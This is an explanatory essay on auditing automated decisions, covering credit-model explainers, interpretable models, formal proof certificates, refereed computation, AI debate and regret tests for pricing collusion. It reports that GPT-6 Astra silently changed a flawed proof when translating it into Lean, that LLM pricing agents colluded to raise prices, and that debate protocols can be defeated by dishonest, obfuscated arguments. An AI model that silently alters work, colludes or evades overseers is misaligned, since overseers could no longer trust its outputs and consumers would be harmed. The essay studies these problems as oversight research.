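The last column, calculated from the paper's prediction errors, gives the share of the differences in repayment that each model predicts. With no constraint, the lender approved majority applicants about 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The general explainer reduced this gap to 0.9 points and the targeted one reduced it almost to zero, with about the same accuracy.

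Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a very simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but their results table shows a reduction of 2.8 points if the lender chooses the simple model and about 3.5 if the regulator does. The figure in the introduction may be the gap that remains under the regulator's choice, which is also 1.0 point. A ban would therefore remove most of the gap, and the main argument against it is the loss of accuracy.

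The gap almost disappears under the targeted explainer, but this result also depends on the 85% threshold. The groups' average scores still differ by 4.0 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. A lender that uses scores to set interest rates or credit limits could keep treating the groups differently.

The general explainer mostly chose variables about late payments and debt collection, which predict default well. The targeted explainer added variables such as the average credit limit and whether people pay off their cards in full. These are better indicators of who has had easy access to credit, and so of ethnic group.

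Targeting helped much less in a second test, where the regulator was worried about a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none in good times. The targeted and general explainers both reduced the model's average squared error in a recession from 0.178 to about 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. The variables that predict ordinary default also help to predict default in a recession, so the general explainer already used roughly the right variables.

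### What the regulator has to know already

To use a targeted explainer, the regulator must know which conflict to look for. For example, it might choose five variables to detect a gap between ethnic groups when the model also gives disabled applicants lower scores than their repayment records justify. The regulator would miss this second pattern if it lay entirely in the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. It needs a separate explanation for each conflict it suspects, and if it suspects none, it has only the general explainer.

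The regulator also needs data and technical skill. To set the weights, it must know what its own ideal model would look like. In the credit test, the researchers learned this by training a complex model to the regulator's preferences, using the same records as the lender. Many regulators may lack the resources to do this.

The regulator's task is easier in these tests because the lender is indifferent to the ethnic gap. The lender reports the true weights and chooses the remainder, the part of the model that the explanation leaves out, only for accuracy. If it made more money by turning minority applicants away, it could comply with every weight in the explanation and use the remainder to reject them. The approval results also come only from people who had obtained a card, so they may not hold for applicants whom lenders refused.

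### The case for models that people can read

The regulator would not need an explainer if the lender used a model that people could read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models for decisions that seriously affect people. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. For example, it might have only a few variables, or a risk score that can only rise as missed payments increase.

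Her main example is COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending that ProPublica audited. It uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules. The alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error.

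Complexity also causes practical problems. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they should. A judge who could read the model would see that the factor was missing.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity a myth. When the data come in tables with meaningful variables, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models let her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the method did. The most accurate models were simple ones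 the team had revised in this way.

She also objects to explainers in principle. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether a particular case is among the other 10%.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She accepts that the stronger rule, if applied too broadly, could drive some companies out of useful work. Interpretable models also take more expertise and computing to build, and a company may struggle to make money from a model that consists of three rules anyone can copy.

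Her position is compatible with the condition that Blattner and colleagues derived. If a simple model reproduces the regulator's ideal almost perfectly, banning complex models sacrifices almost nothing and works better than any explainer. The two sides disagree about how often a simple model can do this.

The credit data partly support each view. Boosted trees explained 28% of the variation in repayment, and a linear model, apparently using all 518 variables, explained 26%. The lender's simple model, with five variables, explained 15%. Most of the loss came from dropping variables, and very little from giving up the trees. This supports Rudin's view that complicated methods add little on tabular data. But a list of 518 weights is hardly readable either, and Rudin herself cites evidence that people can handle only about seven things at once.

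Blattner and colleagues got similar results with 10 and 20 variables. However, an automatic procedure chose those variables, whereas Rudin wants experts to construct and keep revising them. Nobody tested a model built her way on the credit data, so the accuracy of the best readable model is unknown. Her weaker rule would give regulators this figure, which they need to decide whether a ban is worthwhile.

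Rudin's evidence mainly concerns predictions about people or equipment from tables of data. It does not show that a few rules could replace a program that plans delivery routes or an AI agent that writes research papers. Banning complex models may mean doing without systems like these.

### How explanations mislead

A simplified explanation can mislead a regulator without anyone intending it. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS program's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model may have predicted the scores well by using information that COMPAS never had. Rudin prefers to call such a model a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

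A regulator concerned about unequal results can still learn from the linear model that scores differ between groups, which is also how the targeted explainer works. But the linear model does not show that the program it summarizes uses the same variables.

Other explanations are accurate but incomplete. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. Rudin shows an image of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network relies on, but not how it distinguishes a dog from a flute. A company can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. Blattner and colleagues cite 2020 work by Dylan Slack and others on attacks that fool two popular explainers, LIME and SHAP.

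SHAP is a feature attribution method, meaning it gives each variable a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that are supposed to make them reliable. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its variables, each variable's contribution depends only on that variable's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

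Suppose a lender scores applicants only by income, and one applicant has a predicted chance of repayment of 60%, compared with an average of 50%. Because the explanation method is complete, income must contribute +10 points. This number depends only on her score and the average, so it would be the same whether the score rises or falls with income near her current level. She cannot learn from it whether earning more would help her.

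Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any number of variables. Take any behaviour of the model near the applicant and any contribution for the variable in question. If the type of model is flexible enough, some model has both. Now suppose that someone uses the contributions alone to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Let a be the chance of a correct answer for the rising model on which the person does worst, and b the same for falling models. Then

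a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the contributions can guarantee anything better than a coin toss.

This result concerns the worst case. It does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, since the methods then give the right answer. Real models might also be easier to interpret than the worst ones, so the researchers trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a variable, and whether the prediction was sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the example, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to chance.

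Attributions may also be unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that for 68% of 77 public datasets, SHAP's ranking of variables was unstable when they retrained the models, because correlated variables can stand in for one another. The three are independent researchers, and other groups would need to confirm the figure.

### Asking the model directly

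Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, a lender can enter a higher income and check the new score. An outsider can do the same with black-box access, which is permission to send the system inputs and see its outputs.

The cost depends on how many variables might matter together. The researchers consider a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs do. They want to know whether changing some inputs by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. For n random trials on one variable, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

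1 − (1 − 0.4)^n

so five trials give a chance of about 92%. For 10 variables that may act in combination, the researchers put the number at roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. Each extra variable multiplies the number by about 2.5, which means around 200 million trials for 20 variables. Direct questioning therefore works well for a narrow question about one applicant, but no one could use it to search all 518 variables for an unknown problem.

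The theorem does not directly undermine the explainers that Blattner and colleagues propose, because their regression describes how scores vary across a whole population, while the theorem concerns what would happen if one person's data changed. But both groups of researchers conclude that a tool built to answer a particular question does better than a general description of the model, and neither offers much help to a regulator that does not know what to ask.

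### Explaining an optimisation program from outside

A dispatcher who asks why a routing program left a parcel off the van wants a shorter answer than a list of the millions of alternatives it compared. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) describes an explainer for such programs called CLEMO, which uses a simple model to predict how the best plan and its value change when the inputs change slightly.

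One test of CLEMO used the knapsack problem, in which a program fills a limited space with items of different values and weights to get the highest total value. The test had 40 such problems with 25 items each, and the program could take fractions of items. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the best solutions. In another test, CLEMO predicted the shortest path through a network, which a standard algorithm had already found.

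An explanation of a plan must be consistent with itself. Suppose one simple model predicts which items go into the van and another predicts the value of the load. The first might predict a set of items worth $450 while the second predicts a value of $500. The researchers therefore measured this inconsistency as well as accuracy, and compared CLEMO with regressions and decision trees that predict each part of the answer separately.

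Such an explanation could show a dispatcher that the parcel would have gone on the van if it had weighed two kilos less, but not whether the plan was the best available. If the solver had stopped too early or the company had entered the wrong weights, CLEMO would describe how a bad plan responds to changes in the inputs.

### Reasons for the person affected

Even if a regulator is satisfied that a lender's model is accurate and treats groups equally, a refused applicant could still object that nobody has told her why she was refused. In his United Nations University article, Marwala argues that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. A person needs to know the reason for a decision before she can challenge it.

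European data protection law gives people some rights over automated decisions, but for years it was unclear what those rights required. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. Rudin pointed out that companies might have to provide an explanation, but that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

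In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union resolved part of this doubt in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its assessment. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result may. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

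A lender can often provide such an explanation without retracing how it reached its decision. It can run the model again with $1,000 less debt and tell the applicant whether she would have qualified. This answers her question directly, whereas a list of SHAP contributions might not. Rudin doubts that it is enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person. One applicant could pay off $1,000 within a month, while another would find it easier to work more hours.

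An applicant who receives a truthful explanation of this kind still cannot tell whether the lender demands more of people from her ethnic group. To find that out, someone has to compare many applicants, as the regulator does with a targeted explainer. But she could not use the regulator's five weights to work out what to change before she applies again.

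## Checking the result instead of the search

A dispatcher cannot use an explainer to judge whether a delivery plan is good, but for some tasks the program that finds the plan can also produce a certificate, which is evidence of the plan's quality. Anyone can check the certificate without following the search.

To show that 8,051 is not prime, someone could divide it by each prime in order and find on the 23rd division that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Those two factors are a certificate, because anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method finds the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but a phone can still do the multiplication at once.

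Nobody has proved that finding is harder than checking in general, and computer scientists have sometimes overestimated how hard finding is. In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any program must solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic also posted a refutation and that a simpler one followed within a month. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the new algorithm is still too slow to settle whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. Auditors lose nothing when finding gets easier, because they value a certificate for being easy to check and don't need one if they can solve the problem themselves.

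### A delivery plan with a proven bound

Suppose a routing program finds a plan that costs $105 and proves a lower bound of $100, meaning that no plan can cost less than that. The best possible plan then costs between $100 and $105, so the program's plan costs at most 5% more than the best one.

A dispatcher can check such a bound with a table of road costs. A round trip uses exactly two roads at every address, one to arrive and one to leave. Adding up their costs at every address, including the depot, counts each road twice, so the trip costs half the total. If the dispatcher instead adds up the costs of the two cheapest roads at every address, no trip can cost less than half the total. Suppose half the total is $90.

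The program can often raise this figure. Say one customer lives on a remote farm, and the program pretends that every road to the farm costs $10 less. Every trip uses two of those roads, so every trip becomes exactly $20 cheaper. The halved total falls by only $10, to $80, as long as the farm roads are still not among the two cheapest at any other address. No trip can cost less than $80 at the pretend prices, so none can cost less than $100 at the real ones. In 1970, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a stronger version of this method that adjusts the road prices at every address.

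The list of price adjustments is the certificate. The program may have searched for a long time to find good ones, but any adjustments give a valid bound, so the dispatcher doesn't need to know how the program found them. The method also works for much larger problems. In 2009, David Applegate and colleagues published a certificate for the shortest tour of 85,900 points, a problem that had taken about 136 years of computer time to solve.

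A plan with a 5% gap may still be the best possible, because the bound may be too low. The bound also depends on the table of costs. If the company entered the wrong travel times or left out overtime, the program could certify a plan that loses money every day.

### A proof that nobody can read

A certificate can be useful even if it is far too long for a person to read. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to find out whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

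This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The certificate for the colouring up to 7,824 is a list of 7,824 colours, and a short program can confirm that each triple contains both colours. There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, a number with 2,356 digits, and the proof that every one of them fails takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 250,000 years to read that much ordinary English text.

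A small program can check the proof because it deals with one line at a time. Each line states a condition that any successful colouring must meet. To confirm a typical line, the checker assumes the condition fails and follows the colours this forces on other numbers until they break an earlier condition. The last line is a contradiction, so no colouring can succeed. The check does not depend on how the original program produced these lines, and it would have failed if a bug had produced a false one.

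People still had to check that the conditions at the start of the proof described the colouring problem correctly. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later did this with Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Nobody has reviewed the path to this result, or ever will, but people have good reason to accept it. So premise 2 of the central argument, that people can oversee a decision only if they have reviewed its path, is false for problems with a precise statement and a certificate.

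### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was also releasing many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the 722 manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof.

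When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's basic axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. People still have to trust the checking program and decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, if a formal definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, any theorem about all such objects is automatically true. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

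How hard this is depends on the length of the statement and its definitions rather than the length of the proof. One of the manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a rigged statement.

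A more extreme case followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the same function. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and the Lean code ran to 17 million lines. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Alpöge said that he was publishing before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics.

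Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that experts still accept the result, although one critic has insisted that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis. To show that the experts are wrong, a critic would need to find a mistake in the short formal statement or in the checkers, but would not have to read 17 million lines.

Certificates can take a long time to produce. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to write and check the formal proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

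That formal proof does not match the paper OpenAI published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that some formal steps differ from the written ones or establish something weaker. For example, OpenAI's paper claims an estimate that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. They say the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not say the proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

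Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The claim is true, but the proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the check had passed might have believed the original proof was correct. A successful check is therefore enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but not for an engineer who wants to reuse a step from the written proof.

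The manuscripts without a formal proof, which cover more than half of the main results, are less certain to be correct. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three, because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's claim that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results still had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

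Reviewers' time limits how quickly anyone can check results. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally checked, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers. In August, it had taken responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for the correctness of ten earlier results.

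Outsiders also need access to the proof. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles. The Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Other mathematicians cannot check the proof until it is released.

### Settling a dispute by checking one step

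Many computations come without a certificate. A bank might run a program for a million steps to estimate its possible losses, and a regulator might not have a computer powerful enough to repeat the run. If a second party repeats the run and gets a different estimate, the regulator can work out who is wrong by checking a single step. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called refereed computation, in 2011.

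Suppose the run has 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576. The program's state is everything it holds in memory at a given moment, and a fingerprint is a short code calculated from that state. In practice, two different states never have the same fingerprint. The regulator acts as referee:

1. The two parties agree on the program and its starting data, and each sends the referee a fingerprint of its final state. The two fingerprints differ.
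2. The referee asks both for a fingerprint of the state after step 524,288, halfway through. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half. If they differ, it began in the first half.
3. The referee halves the disputed stretch again in the same way, to 262,144 steps, then 131,072, and so on. After 20 halvings, one step is left.
4. The parties now agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and sees which party got it wrong.

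The parties send the referee only the few values that the step uses, with a short proof that these values belong to the state whose fingerprint they both accepted. The referee therefore doesn't need a copy of the whole memory. A run of a billion steps would need only 30 halvings.

The method works only if at least one party runs the program correctly and takes part in the dispute. If both make the same mistake, they send the same fingerprints and the referee sees no disagreement. The two parties should therefore use different equipment and ideally have no interest in protecting each other. Both must also run the full program.

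The program must give exactly the same result every time, which is hard to ensure with neural networks. Computers round off decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the 16th decimal place. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest parties could get different fingerprints. *Verde*, a 2025 paper by Arasu Arun and colleagues, adapts refereed computation to machine learning and fixes the order of these operations. If an AI agent searches the web, the parties would also have to replay a recording of everything it received.

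A referee who follows this procedure knows that the bank ran the agreed program correctly. But if the program underestimates the risk of a housing crash, both parties will get the same wrong figure.

### From computations to arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar procedure for arguments in their 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one AI tells a retailer that a new warehouse will pay for itself within four years, based on claims about rent, wages and the number of parcels. The other AI disputes only the number of parcels, so the first AI breaks that figure down by region. The dispute keeps narrowing until it concerns one contract, which the judge can read.

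Irving and colleagues showed that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could in principle settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take impossibly long. A single AI arguing to the same judge could establish much less, because no opponent would show the judge the weak points in its argument.

But a debater can point to a flaw only if it knows where the flaw is. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. Its opponent can run a standard test and learn that the number is not prime, so at least one of the million claims must be false. Neither debater knows which one, because finding out would require factoring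 the number, and no known method is fast enough.

In this example the judge could also run the standard test, but there may be no such test for a business argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A rule that the opponent wins whenever an argument is too long to check would not solve the problem, because honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too.

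In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one estimate to challenge, and the debate continues about that claim. If an argument rests on 1,000 claims and one of them is false, the estimator can give each a probability of 99.9%. The prover cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong unless it knows which claim is false.

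The three researchers prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 1,000 claims to be true is unstable. If the claims are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover must therefore find a more stable argument, and some true claims may not have one.

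Experiments give debate moderate support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate also helped AI judges when the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but results were mixed when debaters and judges had the same information.

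Two studies from 2025 tested harder conditions. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, some with strong prior beliefs, to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. The judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after advice from one AI, though people with sceptical views improved less. Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker, a gap at which a chess player would expect to score about 9%, it won about 52% of debate games but only about 10% of games that involved finding hidden flaws in code.

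A judge can often settle a question about a story by reading a quoted sentence, so these experiments hardly test arguments with a flaw that neither side can find. Debate also requires two systems that disagree when one of them is wrong, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Proving a property, or proving which model ran

Formal verification can prove a fact about a neural network for every input in a stated range. A lender might want to prove that more debt never raises an applicant's score, for all incomes between $20,000 and $100,000 and all debts below $50,000. Random tests could miss a small region where the score rises. A verification program either proves that no such region exists or produces a counterexample, which is a certificate that the lender can check by running the model.

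Verification is hard because the units in a common type of network can each be on or off, depending on their input. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of about this size, for a system that warns aircraft about possible collisions, by ruling out most combinations in large groups. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become too slow to use on some networks.

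The lender's proof would not cover incomes above $100,000 or show whether the scores predict repayment. Someone also has to write the property as a formula. That is easy for "more debt never raises the score", but nobody knows how to do it for "the advice is sound".

A company might also show the regulator one model and use another on its customers. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to that model. With each decision, it can issue a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. The regulator can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, so the company keeps its trade secrets. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than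 200 kilobytes.

Such a proof shows which model produced the output, but not whether the output is good. A lender that committed to a discriminatory model could prove that it used that model for every refusal. But the proof makes other audits more useful, because a regulator who has tested the committed model for discrimination can be sure that the lender uses the same model on customers.

### Loans and strategies

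All these methods need a precise statement to check. For a five-year loan to a bakery, for example, a bank can prove which model scored the application and that more debt would not have raised the score. Staff can confirm that the income figure matches the tax return and that the loan is within the bank's written limits.

None of this shows whether the bakery has a 90% chance of repaying. If the bakery defaults, the forecast may still have been right, since one in ten such borrowers would be expected to default. The bank can compare its forecasts with the outcomes of thousands of loans, but some of those outcomes take five years to arrive, and by then the bank may have replaced the model several times. If the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out whether the bakery would have repaid it.

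A corporate strategy is harder still to check. Suppose an AI system proposes a network of warehouses that costs $105 million a year, with a proof that no network could serve the forecast sales for less than $100 million. Sales then turn out a third lower than forecast, and a smaller network could have handled them for $70 million. The proof was correct, but the company is spending 50% more than it needed to. A debate might have narrowed the disagreement to the sales forecast, but the judge could have checked only past sales.

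The directors may not even agree on the strategy's goal. One may want profit within three years, while another wants to keep jobs in a particular town. They can settle on a goal and ask for a certificate that the plan meets it, but they remain responsible for the goal and the forecast. For this kind of decision, an auditor should report separately what the certificate covers and what depends on the directors' judgement.

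Prices are easier to judge than strategies because sales respond within days or weeks. An economist can therefore use sales records to estimate regret, which is how much better the seller would have done by following a specified alternative.

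## Testing from market data whether a pricing algorithm competes

Suppose two online shops sell rival brands of headphones, and each uses an algorithm that tries different prices and learns which earn the most. If both prices settle at a high level, a competition regulator will want to know whether the algorithms are still competing. Even if it can't read the algorithms, the regulator can use sales records to check whether each shop passed up profits that a competing seller would have taken. A shop's statement that its algorithm maximises profit is little help, because a shop can raise its profit either by competing well or by colluding.

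### How prices rise without an agreement

American courts generally require an express agreement before they hold firms liable for collusion. Firms do not break the law just by watching and anticipating each other in ways that keep prices high. Algorithmic collusion means that learning algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing pricing programs that used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally experiments. The programs could remember the previous round's prices. They learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own and then raise prices slowly again, which made undercutting unprofitable. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*,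 points out that an inspector would find no intent to collude in the source code. He also describes work by Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which programs with no memory of past prices reached high prices through statistical mistakes, because they treated the profit from each price as stable when it depended on a rival that was also learning.

Some economists doubted that this would happen in real markets, partly because Q-learning needs long and costly training, which language models don't need. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices for competing firms. Each model saw all past prices and its own sales, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was a computer, and the models could communicate only through prices. Prices quickly rose above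 the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would. When they mentioned that lower prices could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To test why, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced the model's written reasoning with passages about avoiding price wars from other runs. The model then set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 revision that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models selling several products divided the markets between themselves.

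### Looking for profit that a seller gave up

A competing seller charges the price that earns it the most, given what its rivals are doing. A seller that colludes to keep its price high gives up the extra profit it could make by undercutting them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators measure this forgone profit from data the seller records while its algorithm is in use.

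Suppose a shop charges $10 for an item that costs it $4, and 50% of visitors buy. At $8, 90% would have bought. The shop earned an average of (10 − 4) × 0.5 = $3.00 per visitor, but could have earned (8 − 4) × 0.9 = $3.60. The difference of $0.60 per visitor is the shop's regret, and the shop fails the test if the regulator allows only $0.20.

The regulator may not know the shop's cost. If the item costs $5.50, both prices earn $2.25 and the regret is zero. If it costs $6, the higher price is better. The regulator therefore sets a range of plausible costs and uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. If the range includes a cost of $5.50 or more, the shop passes with the same sales data.

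Most algorithms charge many different prices. Calibrated regret is the average gain from replacing each price, wherever the seller used it, by the best substitute for that price:

R = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_{t: p_t = p} [(q − c)·x_t(q) − (p − c)·x_t(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the unit cost, p_t is the price in round t, and x_t(p) is the share of buyers who would buy at price p in that round. If the shop charged $10 in half of its rounds and $8 in the other half, and no other price would have earned more in the $8 rounds, its calibrated regret would be $0.30.

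A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. External regret can miss collusion when a seller knows something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, converted here to dollars, the headphones cost one shop $10 and the other $20, and buyers value each brand at anything up to $100. Competition would lead to prices of about $50 and $55. Instead, both shops charge $66, but the first recognises buyers who value neither brand above $50 and charges them $30. No single price would have earned the first shop more, so its external regret is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging $60 whenever it charged $66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

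Using calibrated regret also avoids penalising sellers for responding sensibly to information. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so their prices rise and fall together without collusion. Each hotel passes if its weekday price is the best one for weekdays and its weekend price is the best one for weekends.

### The data a seller has to collect

Sales records show how many people bought at $10, but not how many would have bought at $8. To find out, the seller has to charge $8 some of the time, at random. If its algorithm has a 5% chance of charging $8 in each round, the auditor gives each sale at that price a weight of 20. The average of these weighted sales over all rounds is an unbiased estimate of how much the seller would have sold per round if it had always charged $8.

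The seller therefore logs the price in each round, the sales at that price, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each possible price. The seller does not have to disclose its code or its rivals' prices. Hartline and colleagues prefer using these logs to reading the code or testing the algorithm on simulated markets. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, and a simulated market may not resemble the real one. A company could also write software that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

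The 2024 method required the seller to have some chance of trying every possible price in every round. This excluded many competitive sellers, such as a shop that always charges $2.99 rather than $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and fills in missing data with assumptions unfavorable to the seller. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did try. Regret calculated this way is called pessimistic regret.

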